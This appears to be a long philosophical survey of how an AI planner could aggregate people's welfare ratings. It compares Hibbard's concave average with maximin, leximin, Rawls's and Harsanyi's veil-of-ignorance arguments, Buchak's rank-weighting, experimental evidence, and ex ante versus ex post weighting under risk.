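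Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden named these faults in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (2010). The utilitarian sum and concave weighting permit the tyranny of aggregation, in which tiny gains to enough well-off people justify a much larger loss to the worst off. Leximin permits the tyranny of non-aggregation, in which a tiny gain to the worst off justifies substantial losses to any number of well-off people. Fleurbaey and Tungodden proved that a rule can hardly avoid both if it satisfies replication invariance, which requires the ranking of two outcomes to stay the same when everyone in both is copied the same number of times.

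A numerical illustration by Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, shows how the conflict arises. It uses two principles that sound modest:

- If the worst off are below 10 and the best off above 80, it is an improvement to give one of the worst off at least 2 units at a cost of at most 1 unit to each of the best off, however many there are.
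- In a population of five or more, it is an improvement if one person loses less than 5 units and everybody else gains at least 50.

Suppose 100 people are at 0 and 400 are at 200. By the first principle, raising one poor person to 3 and lowering every rich person by 1 is an improvement. Doing this for each poor person in turn leaves 100 people at 3 and 400 at 100. Each step is an improvement, so the final distribution is better than the original. But in a society one hundredth the size, the second principle implies that one person at 0 and four at 200 is better than one at 3 and four at 100. By replication invariance, the same ranking holds for the 500 people, which contradicts the first result.

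One possible escape is to give up replication invariance. The geometric Gini rule gives the best-off position a weight of 1, the next 2, the next 4, and so on, so the worst-off position outweighs all the others combined. This protects the worst off from being sacrificed for trivial gains to others, but a large enough gain to others can still outweigh a small enough loss. However, the rule's rankings depend on population size. It ranks (3, 10) above (5, 5), by 16 to 15, but with two copies of each person it ranks the equal distribution higher, by 75 to 66. In a population of billions it is close to leximin anyway, because the twenty-first worst-off person has less than a millionth of the worst-off person's weight. Sakamoto objects that rules of this type protect minorities too much and neglect everyone else. He shows that protection for the worst off can be combined with a principle under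 which large gains to a big enough share of the population outweigh one person's small loss, but not if the principle sets a fixed number of gainers instead of a share.

Another way to avoid the problem is to compare outcomes in pairs and pick the one where the largest individual complaint is smaller. The number of people on each side then makes little difference, and a better-off person can still win by having much more at stake. Fleurbaey and colleagues show that this method can produce cycles. If complaints are shortfalls in the square root of a person's benefits, then (1, 1, 15) beats (1, 0, 17), which beats (0, 0, 25), which beats (1, 1, 15). An AI with those three options would have no best choice, and Hibbard favours utility functions because they rule out such cycles.

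A more promising compromise is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as prioritarianism with a lexical threshold. It sets a minimum acceptable level of well-being and gives gains below that threshold absolute priority over gains above it, with concave weighting on each side. Trivial gains to comfortable people could then never justify leaving Jones in agony, and the AI would still add up gains when choosing between groups of desperate people. However, a trivial loss to one desperate person would outweigh any benefit to people above the threshold. That seems easier to accept than giving the same priority to the least contented member of a society where everyone is comfortable.

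### The person nothing can satisfy

One of Hibbard's technical objections to maximin concerns people who are "inconsolably dissatisfied". Suppose a man rates every future at 0.05, and everyone else can have at least 0.06. The minimum can't exceed 0.05, so maximin gives the AI no reason to raise the others from 0.06 to 0.9. Leximin solves this problem because the man's rating is the same in every future, so the comparison moves on to the next worst-off person.

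The outcome is much worse if making him very slightly more satisfied takes enormous resources. Suppose devoting most of the world's resources to him would raise his rating from 0.0500 to 0.0501 and lower everyone else's from 0.8 to 0.1. Maximin and leximin both recommend this, whether he is dissatisfied because he is in constant pain or merely because he is bitter that his neighbours are free. Under the square-root curve, his gain would add about 0.0002 to the sum, and a single other person's fall from 0.8 to 0.799 would subtract more than twice that, so the AI would refuse.

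In Hibbard's design, the AI's estimates for the man whose rating never changes would probably differ slightly between futures. They might be 0.05000 for one and 0.05001 for another, and leximin gives that difference absolute priority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that leximin violates continuity, the condition that sufficiently small changes in well-being do not reverse a ranking. For example, (0.2, 0.9, 0.9) ranks above (0.2, 0.3, 0.3), but lowering the first person's 0.2 to 0.1999 in the better outcome reverses the order. Rounding to hundredths would restore some ties, but a move from 0.0549 to 0.0551 would then count as a rise from 0.05 to 0.06.

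Maximin also suits a planner badly if it can question only a sample of the population. A random sample can give a good estimate of an average, but it will probably miss the worst-off person in a large country. Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, study an AI that maximises a power mean of people's utilities, with the minimum as a limiting case. They prove that nearly optimal policies exist, given a sufficiently accurate model of society, but the theorem covers only finite exponents and so excludes the minimum.

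### Politics and death

Hibbard also doubted that maximin was politically realistic. Mature democracies give extra help to their least well-off citizens, but even the most progressive help other people too. Leximin partly answers this objection, since an AI following it would help other people whenever the worst off had nothing at stake. But it would still sacrifice other people's interests whenever they conflicted with those of the worst off. Sakamoto warns that a society which imposes great losses on the majority for one person's small gain cannot be stable, because the majority could ostracise that person.

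The remaining objection to maximin concerns people who die. If the AI gives a dead person a rating of 0, or keeps their last rating while alive, that rating may set a minimum that the AI can never raise. Dropping them from the calculation, or giving them a higher rating than they had, would restore the incentive to let dissatisfied people die. Hibbard saw no good solution and counted this as a reason to prefer the concave average.

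If the dead are rated 0, every future in which at least one person dies has a minimum of 0, so maximin ranks a future with one death no higher than human extinction. Leximin ranks extinction lower because extinction puts everyone at 0. A designer who uses leximin can therefore rate the dead 0 to remove any incentive to let dissatisfied people die, without paralysing the AI.

But with this combination, if everyone alive has a rating above 0, a future with fewer deaths always ranks higher, whatever life is like for the survivors. The AI would lower eight billion people's ratings to 0.01 to prevent one death. Hospitals and road planners routinely accept some risk of death to make life better in other ways. The AI could make that trade with a square-root curve, but never under leximin.

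### Worst-off groups

Maximin is less extreme when it applies to groups, as Rawls intended. Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006), in *Who are the least advantaged?*, point out that his difference principle gives priority to the total or average benefits of the least advantaged group, which includes more people than the very worst off. An insatiable person would then be only one member of the group, and the AI would gain little by devoting everything to them. People outside the group would still have no protection against large losses.

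*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) applies the group version of maximin to language model training. It learns a separate reward model for each group of annotators, then trains the language model to maximise the reward of whichever group is doing worst. A penalty for moving too far from the original model limits how much training can change the model on that group's behalf.

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, give an example in which recording each group's preferences separately helps. Half the population gives options A, B and C rewards of 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half gives them 0, 1/2 and 1. If developers pool everyone's comparisons, the three options look equally good, and a random choice could fall on A or C, giving half the population a reward of 0. Maximising the worse-off group's reward selects B. Any strictly concave weighting would also select B, so the example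 supports recording preferences by group more than it supports maximin.

The group version also requires an accurate estimate of what the worst-off group wants. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) found that MaxMin-RLHF's answers scored worse with the minority when the minority made up a smaller share of the population. A small group supplies few comparisons, so its reward model has little data to learn from. The paper proposes learning traits the groups share, so that data from the majority improves the estimate of what the minority wants.

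## Rawls's argument and Harsanyi's reply

Hibbard took maximin from Rawls, softened it into a concave average, and still cited Rawls to justify it. Rawls argues for prioritizing the worst off using a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society before they know who they will be in it. Whether this thought experiment supports a concave average depends on how those people would choose and what they would be distributing.

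### The argument from the original position

In Rawls's thought experiment, the members of a society must agree on principles for its basic institutions, such as its constitution, property law and markets. They choose behind a "veil of ignorance". None of them knows their own class, talents, religion or aims in life, though they know general facts about economics and psychology. Each wants to do as well as possible for themselves and their descendants, but someone who might turn out to be either a landlord or a tenant has no reason to choose rules that favour landlords. Rawls calls this the original position, and he regards institutions as just if they follow the principles that rational people would choose there.

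In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls argues that these people would compare societies by looking at the worst position in each. He admits that maximin is usually a bad rule for choosing under uncertainty, and defends it here because he thinks the original position has three unusual features:

- The choosers have no sound basis for probabilities. They don't know their society's history or how many people occupy each position in it.
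- They can guarantee themselves an acceptable minimum, and they care little about gaining more than that.
- The alternatives include outcomes they could hardly accept. If a society aimed at the highest average utility, for example, it might deny some people basic freedoms because doing so raised the average.

Someone in that situation would be foolish to risk an acceptable life for a slightly better one. They would therefore choose Rawls's difference principle, which permits social and economic inequalities only if they are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged.

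Rawls's argument depends mostly on the second and third features, but they don't fully justify maximin. If people care little about gains above an acceptable minimum, they have no strong reason to keep raising the lowest position once it reaches that minimum. The argument supports a guaranteed minimum at least as well as maximin, so it is closer to the lexical threshold discussed in the previous section than to leximin or Hibbard's curve.

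### An equal chance of being anyone

The economist John Harsanyi had used the same thought experiment in 1953, four years before Rawls first published on it, and had reached a utilitarian conclusion. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, restates his version as a reply to Rawls. The chooser assumes an equal chance of being each of the $n$ members of society, with that person's circumstances and tastes, and maximises expected utility:

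$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{n}\,u_i$$

The expected utility for Harsanyi's chooser equals the average utility of the society. In the ten-person example from the first section, the chooser compares a certain 0.6 with a nine-in-ten chance of 0.7 and a one-in-ten chance of 0. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.63, so the chooser takes it, and one of the ten people is ruined.

Rawls granted that if we assign probabilities without evidence, we should make them equal, but he objected to assigning them at all in that case. Harsanyi replied that we can't avoid assigning them. Suppose you can choose between \$100 if a certain candidate wins an election and \$100 if she loses. Whichever you choose, you act as if that result were at least as likely as the other. By the same reasoning, someone who follows maximin acts as if the worst outcome were almost certain, and Harsanyi saw no justification for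 such pessimism.

In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, Weithman (2025) gives a better reason for withholding the probabilities. The number of people in each social class depends on which principles the choosers adopt and how later governments apply them. To predict the classes that would result from maximising average utility, the choosers would need to know, among many other things, how much satisfaction different workers get from different jobs at different wages. Weithman doubts that anyone could know this.

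Rawls's doubt has less force against Hibbard's AI, which is designed to forecast whole futures and get a rating of each one from every modelled person. If those forecasts are reasonably accurate, they show how many people would end up at each level. Harsanyi's argument can then proceed, and it supports the plain average that Hibbard wanted to improve on.

Hibbard can get his curve from Harsanyi in one way. Harsanyi uses von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which are derived from people's choices between gambles. Rawls objected that these numbers reflect a taste for gambling, and that this taste has no moral significance. Harsanyi answered that they show how much people care about things. If a man pays \$5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of \$1,000, then \$1,000 must matter to him at least a thousand times as much as \$5 does.

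Hibbard's ratings don't come from choices between gambles, so they may not match Harsanyi's scale. If those choices showed that people's utilities were the square roots of their ratings, Harsanyi's chooser would maximise the average of the square roots, which is Hibbard's formula with a square-root curve. But the curve would only convert one scale into another, as in the earlier case of people who are sparing with high ratings, and wouldn't give anyone priority. Designers would have to find the curve by studying how people choose between gambles, and Harsanyi's argument would give them no reason to bend it further.

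### Absurd advice, and Rawls's answer

Harsanyi also attacked maximin directly, arguing that someone who always followed it could never cross a street, because a car might hit them. In his main example, a New Yorker must choose between a tedious, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so maximin recommends the tedious job, no matter how safe the plane is or how good the Chicago job is.

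The example is a weak objection to a concave curve. It counts against maximin because maximin ignores probabilities, but Hibbard's formula takes them into account. If death has a utility of 0, the New York job 0.3 and the Chicago job 0.9, a chooser who maximises expected utility takes the flight when the chance of a crash is below two in three. One who first takes the square root of each utility still accepts a high risk, taking the flight when the chance is below about 42 per cent.

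Harsanyi thought maximin was equally absurd when used as a moral rule. In his example, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Harsanyi argued that under the difference principle, the doctor would have to treat the cancer patient, who is less fortunate, even though the drug would do the other patient far more good.

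Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, replied that maximin as a criterion of fair distribution and maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty are "two very different things", and set out to defend the first without relying on the second. He added that the criterion was never meant for small-scale decisions, such as how a doctor should treat patients. Harsanyi called this "a singularly inept defense". He argued that a health service dividing its budget among hundreds of thousands of patients faces the doctor's choice on a larger scale, and asked at what number of people the moral principles were supposed to change.

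Harsanyi is right that numbers alone can't matter. But Rawls's restriction is better understood as a claim about the kind of thing the principle governs. As Weithman stresses, Rawls held that the right principle for a thing depends on its nature, and he designed the difference principle for the basic structure of a society. Hibbard's AI would make decisions of every kind, from designing institutions to allocating a single dose of medicine, so Rawls's argument, even if it succeeds, covers only some of them.

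Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about more than how to handle probabilities. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that they built different moral ideals into their thought experiments. Harsanyi's equal chances express impersonality, while Rawls wanted to represent autonomy and reciprocity as well as impartiality. Rawls's best-known complaint about utilitarianism is that it ignores the separateness of persons, because it applies to a whole society a rule that suits one person's choices. One person may reasonably accept a small risk of 0 for a good chance of 0.7. But in the resulting society, the person who ends up at 0 gains nothing from the other nine having 0.7. A concave average requires larger gains before it permits this sacrifice, but still permits it on the same grounds, so Rawls's complaint applies to Hibbard's formula too.

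### Buchak's middle position

The philosopher Lara Buchak accepts Harsanyi's equal chances but drops his assumption that a rational person must maximise expected utility. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, starts from her own theory of rational choice, in which people may also differ in how much weight they give to the worse possibilities. Suppose someone is considering a job at a start-up:

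| Result | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 20% | 1 |
| Moderate success | 50% | 4 |
| Great success | 29% | 6 |
| Amazing success | 1% | 7 |

The start-up's expected utility is 4.01, slightly better than a safe job worth 4. One can also calculate this by starting with the guaranteed 1 and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by the chance of getting at least that far: 1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1. Buchak lets a cautious person shrink those chances with a risk function $r$. If $r(p) = p^2$, then 0.8 becomes 0.64, 0.3 becomes 0.09 and 0.01 becomes 0.0001. The start-up is then worth about 3.1, so the cautious person keeps the safe job.

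Behind the veil, probabilities become shares of the population. With utilities in order from the lowest, $u_1$, to the highest, $u_n$, the value of a society is

$$u_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{n} r\!\left(\frac{n-i+1}{n}\right)(u_i - u_{i-1})$$

The fraction is the share of people who have at least $u_i$. The formula gives the average if $r(p) = p$, and maximin if $r(p) = 0$ for every $p$ below 1. With $r(p) = p^2$, the unequal future in the ten-person example is worth 0.81 × 0.7, or 0.567, so the chooser prefers 0.6 for everyone.

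Reasonable people differ in how much risk they will take, so Buchak needs an argument for choosing cautiously, which she bases on how we decide for others. Suppose an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and you can't tell whether he has a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle, whereas ice is safe but helps only a little. He might reasonably choose heat for himself, but if you don't know his attitude to risk, you should give him ice. You should do so even if you learn that most people would choose heat, as long as a sizeable minority would not.

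Buchak contrasts this with buying him an ice cream. If you don't know whether he prefers chocolate or vanilla, neither is the default, and it would make sense to go by what most people like. She concludes that we should be as cautious as the most cautious reasonable person when we choose for others whose attitudes we don't know, and that we should choose social rules the same way.

The resulting view gives extra weight to the worse off, as Hibbard wanted, but Buchak distinguishes it from prioritarianism in *Relative Priority*. Prioritarianism weights people by how badly off they are in absolute terms, while Buchak's view weights them by their rank. With three people and $r(p) = p^2$, the lowest gets a weight of 5/9, the middle one 3/9 and the highest 1/9. A small gain to a person at 0.5 therefore counts five times as much when the other two are above them as when both are below. Under a prioritarian's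 concave sum, the gain counts the same in both cases.

The difference can change a decision. In the original ten-person example, an AI with a square-root curve and one with Buchak's rule both choose equality. If everyone in both futures is 0.2 better off, the choice is between 0.8 for all and 0.9 for nine people with 0.2 for the tenth. The AI with Buchak's rule still chooses equality, because the ranks and gaps are the same. The AI with the square-root curve now chooses the sacrifice, by 0.899 to 0.894, because the tenth person is no longer at zero.

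Buchak's rule gives modest protection to someone who is extremely badly off. With $r(p) = p^2$, the worst-off person in a large population counts about twice as much as the person in the middle. In Scanlon's case of the man getting electric shocks in a transmitter room, the AI would leave him there once about 1,200 people were watching the match, compared with 600 under the plain sum. A more risk-averse $r$ would raise the threshold above 1,200.

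Buchak's argument also shares the weak points of Harsanyi's. She assumes without argument that the chooser can compare people's utilities and has an equal chance of being each of them, so Weithman directs his doubts about class sizes at her. Nebel adds in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* that, when outcomes are uncertain, her method can recommend choices that everyone involved would reject.

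The veil of ignorance therefore leads to average utility under Harsanyi's assumptions, to maximin under Rawls's, and to rank-based weights under Buchak's. None of these sets of assumptions leads to a sum of concavely weighted ratings, unless the concave function only converts ratings into Harsanyi's utilities.

### What Rawls shares out, and what he protects first

Even if Hibbard borrowed only Rawls's concern for the worst off, and not the argument behind it, his formula would leave out much of what Rawls relied on to protect people.

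Rawls's difference principle measures advantage by primary goods rather than satisfaction. These are things people need whatever else they want: rights, liberties, opportunities, powers, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect. Hibbard knew that his ratings were subjective. He defended them by arguing that an objective measure would depend on rules, and perhaps on other people's judgement, which would leave room for ambiguity and corruption.

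The two measures can pick out different people as worse off. In the earlier example, Rawls would count the poor man who expects little from life as less advantaged than the wealthy woman who is appalled by poverty, but Hibbard's formula gives her the extra weight. This is a serious weakness in a safeguard for minorities, since people who have long lived with discrimination may have lowered their hopes because of it.

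Rawls also puts equal liberty before the difference principle, so a society may not trade basic liberties for economic gains, even if those gains go to the poorest. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, which applies Rawls to AI, sets out his principles in order. The first gives everyone an equal right to a full set of basic liberties. The second allows inequalities only if they attach to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity and benefit the least advantaged most.

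Suppose a government could ban a small religion, sell its temples and give the money to the poor. The believers' welfare would fall from 0.8 to 0.4, and that of the poorest citizens would rise from 0.10 to 0.11. The ban is justified under maximin, because the poorest gain and are still the worst off. It is justified under a square-root curve once seventeen poor people gain for every believer who loses. Rawls forbids it because it violates liberty of conscience.

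Rawls argues for liberty of conscience from behind the veil of ignorance, where the choosers don't know whether their religion will be the dominant one. Someone who agreed to let the majority's faith suppress the others, hoping to belong to the majority, would not be taking their own convictions seriously. This is a direct argument against the tyranny of the majority, and it relies on the basic liberties to protect minorities. Maximin protects a minority only when its members are also the least advantaged, or would become so.

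Harsanyi thought the priority Rawls gave to basic liberties was too rigid. He argued that economic growth in a poor country might require some limits on civil liberties, and he doubted that a philosopher could rule this out however large the benefit. Rawls did allow exceptions where a society is too poor to make the liberties effective. In other societies, he accepted that protecting them could mean forgoing economic gains. Any safeguard that a majority cannot override will sometimes block a change that would have done more good than harm.

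Rawls also refuses to count some satisfactions at all. People in the original position agree to equal liberty before they know what they will enjoy. A man who later discovers that he enjoys seeing others with less freedom has no claim to that enjoyment, because it requires violating a principle he would have accepted. Harsanyi, though a utilitarian, also came to exclude antisocial preferences from the sum of utilities. Hibbard's formula includes them, and gives them extra weight if the person who holds them is dissatisfied.

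Hibbard states Rawls's first principle correctly in his book but describes it as applying mainly to political constitutions, and he builds only the concern for the least well-off into his formula. He distrusted written rules and suggested that the general population is arguably more trustworthy than rules that a few people must interpret. That view is defensible, but it leads him to leave out the part of Rawls's theory that most restrains majorities and malicious people. A closer follower of Rawls would put the basic liberties outside the sum, as limits on what the AI may do.

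### What people choose behind a veil

Psychologists can imitate the veil of ignorance by having people choose a rule before they learn how it will affect them. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues did this with rules for an AI assistant in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023). They recruited 2,508 people online for five studies and analysed the answers of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant played a tree-harvesting game in a group of four and received a bonus that depended on their harvest. The other three members were computer-controlled, though in most of the studies participants believed they were human. Some fields had many more trees than others.

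Each participant chose which of two principles an AI assistant would follow in helping the group. It could collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping players in the rich fields, or it could help the most disadvantaged players. The researchers call the second principle prioritarian, but they describe it as maximising the minimum outcome, which is closer to maximin than to a concave sum. Some participants chose behind a veil of ignorance, before they knew their own field, and others chose after they knew it.

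In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged were 9.3 times as high behind the veil. They were 2.6 times as high in one larger study and 2.2 times as high in another, where participants played the game in real time. When participants knew that the other players were bots, the odds were still 4.5 times as high. The effect disappeared in the fifth study, which labelled the principles "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed only charts of their results. Seeing the numbers alone did not reliably change people's choices, so the phrase "most disadvantaged" may explain some of the effect in the other studies.

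The researchers then assigned each participant a new field and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. In the second study, 66 per cent of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the disadvantaged kept that choice when it meant losing the assistant's help, compared with 30 per cent of those who had made the same choice knowing their position. Among participants who had chosen to maximise the harvest, 29 per cent of those behind the veil kept their choice when it went against their interests, compared with 33 per cent of those who had known their position.

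These results are relevant to the dispute between Rawls and Harsanyi because the game assigned each participant one of four fields at random, which gave them the kind of chances Harsanyi assumed. Most of those behind the veil still chose to help the worst off. In the first study, attitudes to risk accounted for only 6.5 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while mentions of fairness in participants' explanations accounted for 51.2 per cent. However, participants gave these explanations after choosing and may have been justifying choices they had made for other reasons. The maximum harvesting bonus was also only £1.50, so nobody faced anything like the intolerable outcomes in Rawls's argument.

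The game offered only two principles, so it could not show whether people would prefer something in between. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) tested one such rule, the Nash product, which multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them. Like the score in *GTAlign*, it is equivalent to a concave weighting with a logarithmic curve. American participants imagined that a health department was choosing between three proposals, each with different benefits for three equally large groups, and picked the "best compromise". In one scenario, one proposal would cut the cost of a medical visit by \$1 for one group and \$101 for each of the others, while another would cut it by \$51 for everyone. The first proposal has the larger sum, 203 to 153, but the second has the larger product.

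When the two rules favored different proposals, participants who saw only numbers chose the product rule's proposal in 116 of 216 answers and the sum rule's in 37. With charts, participants chose the product rule's proposal in between 145 and 165 of 216 answers. The answers without charts are less reliable, because even when both rules favored the same proposal, participants chose it in only 56 of 132 answers, not far above the one in three expected from guessing.

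Moore and colleagues also found a strong preference for the product over maximin. This is the best evidence that ordinary people's judgements are closer to something like Hibbard's formula than to either of its rivals. Still, asking for a compromise may have steered people towards proposals that gave something to every group. Every proposal also benefited everyone at least slightly, so nobody had to approve an outcome that ruined someone.

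Evidence of this kind can answer Hibbard's worry about political realism. If people would accept a rule behind a veil and keep accepting it even when it puts them at a disadvantage, a society could probably live with an AI that followed it. The evidence can't establish that the rule is just, as Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge. Majority approval is a weak justification for a rule meant to protect minorities from majority preferences. Neither experiment included participants who wanted to hurt anyone, or a minority whose religion was under threat.

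## Weighting under risk: when the AI overrides what everyone prefers

Most of the examples so far have compared futures that the AI could bring about for certain. In practice, an AI usually chooses between actions with uncertain results, so its designer must decide when to apply the curve. Ex post weighting applies it to each person's utility in each possible future, then averages over the futures. Ex ante weighting calculates each person's expected utility, then applies the curve to that.

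Suppose the curve is the square root and the AI is choosing for two people. Option A gives each of them 0.49 for certain. Under option B, the AI tosses a coin and gives one of them 1 and the other 0.

| | Option A | Option B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's expected utility | 0.49 | 0.50 | B |
| Ex post weighting | 0.70 + 0.70 = 1.40 | 1 + 0 = 1.00 | A |
| Ex ante weighting | 0.70 + 0.70 = 1.40 | 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41 | B |

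If both people want the highest expected utility, both prefer B, but an AI with ex post weighting overrides them and chooses A. It would do so even if A gave them only 0.26 each, because A would still score 1.02. Each person would then lose almost half the utility they could have expected from the coin.

Hibbard's agent is of the ex post kind. His equation 7.15 applies $f$ to each person's rating of one possible future and averages over people. Equation 7.12 then averages the results over the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. With $z$ for a possible future and the notation simplified, the two together give

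$$U = \sum_{z} P(z)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} f(u_d(z))$$

The agent picks the action with the highest expected value of this score. Before applying $f$, it averages only over the different answers a modelled person might give about the same future.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Besides his argument from behind the veil of ignorance, Harsanyi had another argument for adding up utilities, which needs no veil. The theorem in Harsanyi (1955), *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, has three premises:

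- Each person's preferences among gambles obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so they can be represented as maximising an expected utility.
- The planner's preferences obey the same axioms.
- If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is the planner.

It follows that the planner's utility function is a weighted sum of the individual ones, plus a constant:

$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x) + b$$

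A stronger third premise, called ex ante Pareto, adds that the planner must prefer a gamble that is better for someone and worse for nobody. This makes all the weights positive.

The coin toss shows why the premises rule out priority for the worse off. Compare option B with an option that gives both people 0.50 for certain. Each person is indifferent between the two options, so the planner must be too. Because the planner maximises expected utility, its value for B is the average of its values for (1, 0) and (0, 1). If it treats the two people alike, those outcomes are equally good, so each must be as good as (0.5, 0.5). But every strictly concave weighting ranks (0.5, 0.5) above (1, 0). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that any rule satisfying the Pigou-Dalton principle faces a similar conflict, so switching to leximin or to Buchak's rank-based weights would not avoid the problem.

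The theorem allows different people to have different weights, but *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) emphasises that the same weights must apply in every state of the world. A designer could count a poor man's utility double, but would have to keep doing so after he became rich.

Relaxing the third premise slightly gives the designer little extra room to prioritize the worse off. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, considers a planner that may rank a gamble below an alternative that nobody likes better, but by at most $\epsilon$ on the planner's own utility scale. He proves that this planner's utility function is within $\epsilon/2$ of a weighted sum. For the average of square roots, the largest violation is 0.25, so the AI's score stays within 0.125 of the average utility plus 0.125.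 Strong priority for the worse off therefore requires large violations of what everyone prefers.

### The argument about AI

*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the theorem to AI. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want on reflection. The post argues that an AI that maximises expected utility can make a choice that is worse in expectation for everyone in the population if its objective is not a weighted sum of people's utilities. A designer might add a rule that the AI must take any option that is best for everyone, but the AI would then no longer maximise expected utility. The post also rejects a separate term for equality, arguing that people's utility functions already include their aversion to risk.

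*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) says that alignment researchers who defend preference aggregation usually appeal to this theorem, but it questions the theorem's premises. People systematically violate the expected-utility axioms, and they may find some options impossible to compare. The theorem also requires everyone to agree on the probabilities. Hibbard's design avoids this last problem because people only rate futures and the AI supplies the probabilities.

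Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also deny that a rational AI has to maximise expected utility. They are open to prioritarian aggregation in practice, for example when annotators judge whether a model's output is harmful, since the people most exposed to a harm often know most about it. That is a reasonable case for giving some kinds of evidence more weight, but it doesn't help Hibbard's agent, which maximises expected utility by construction and so must sometimes override what everyone prefers if it keeps its curve.

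The two people in the example might not prefer B, since Hibbard's ratings may not match how people choose between gambles. If they valued a gamble by the expected square root of their rating, option A would be worth 0.70 to each of them and option B only 0.50, so the AI would be following their wishes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* point out that Harsanyi's theorem then supports prioritarianism, with the weighting given by the curve that describes people's attitude to risk. Hibbard's designers would need to know that attitude to tell whether the AI was overriding anyone.

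### Rejecting unanimity because someone will lose

A prioritarian can also defend the override. Although both people prefer B before the toss, everyone knows that B will leave somebody at 0, and that person will have good reason to complain.

*Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, 2012) develops this into an argument. Two children will go blind unless a stranger gives them one of two medicines. The first leaves both with considerably impaired vision (utility 0.8). The second gives one child perfect vision (utility 1) and leaves the other severely impaired (0.65), and each child has an equal chance of either result. The second medicine has the higher expected utility for each child, 0.825 against 0.8, so a guardian looking after either child's interests would choose it.

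But Teresa should care about what is actually good for the children, and a guardian who knew how things would turn out could judge that better. If Adam were going to be the lucky one, Bill's informed guardian would object to the risky medicine, and Teresa would side with Bill because he would be worse off. If Bill were going to be lucky, she would side with Adam. So she already knows that she would choose the safe medicine if she had full information, whichever child turned out to be lucky. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think it would be irrational for her to choose otherwise just because she doesn't know which child will lose.

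The argument assumes that Teresa would choose 0.8 for both over 1 and 0.65 if she knew who would get what. Utilitarians and some prioritarians would reject that assumption. For example, an AI with a square-root curve would choose the risky medicine, by 1.81 to 1.79, while one with the curve $-1/u$ would choose the safe one. But anyone who accepts the assumption, as most people drawn to a steep curve would, has a good reason to disregard what everyone prefers in cases like this.

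Such cases also arise in public policy. In 2009, the US Preventive Services Task Force decided against recommending routine mammograms for women aged 40 to 49 because it judged that, for each woman, the expected harms modestly outweighed the expected benefits. Yet screening would have greatly helped the women with undiagnosed cancer, who would otherwise be among the worst off. An AI using ex post weighting with a steep enough curve would have recommended screening.

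### When everyone wins or loses together

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve limit their argument to gambles that produce winners and losers. Suppose instead that the coin gives both people 1 or both people 0. Neither person will end up worse off than the other, and Teresa could not predict what a fully informed guardian would say, because the answer would depend on how the coin lands. The gamble's ex post score is still 1.00, against 1.40 for giving each person 0.49 for certain, so the AI still chooses the certain option.

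Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, calls such an override extreme and hard to justify, since a concern about inequality can't explain it. The philosophers Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve make the same objection with the case of a single patient, who must get treatment before anyone knows whether her impairment will be severe or slight, which are equally likely. One treatment would leave her with a well-being of 4 if it is severe and 7 if it is slight, while the other would leave her with 2 or 10. The second has the higher expected well-being, 6 against 5.5, but a prioritarian weighting that takes the square root of well-being favours the first, by an average of 2.32 to 2.29. Some prioritarians accept this result, because they think a benefit to her is more urgent in the future where she is badly off. Others would apply the weighting only when people's interests conflict.

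Fleurbaey's own solution is the inverse-function rule that Alexandrie described:

$$\sum_{z} P(z)\, f^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i f(u_i(z))\right)$$

The inner part is the level that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution. With a square-root curve, (1, 0) is as good as both people having 0.25, so the original option B is worth 0.25 and the AI chooses A. If both people win or lose together, the gamble is worth 0.50 and the AI takes it.

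This rule gives up separability under risk, so the AI's choice can depend on the utility of someone the choice doesn't affect. Suppose one person could have either a sure 0.49 or a coin flip between 1 and 0, and a stranger's utility is the same either way. If the stranger is at 1, the sure option is better, by 0.72 to 0.63. If the stranger is at 0, the coin flip is slightly better, by 0.1250 to 0.1225. Fleurbaey concedes that it would be cumbersome if decisions today depended on the utility of the dead, as they might under this rule.

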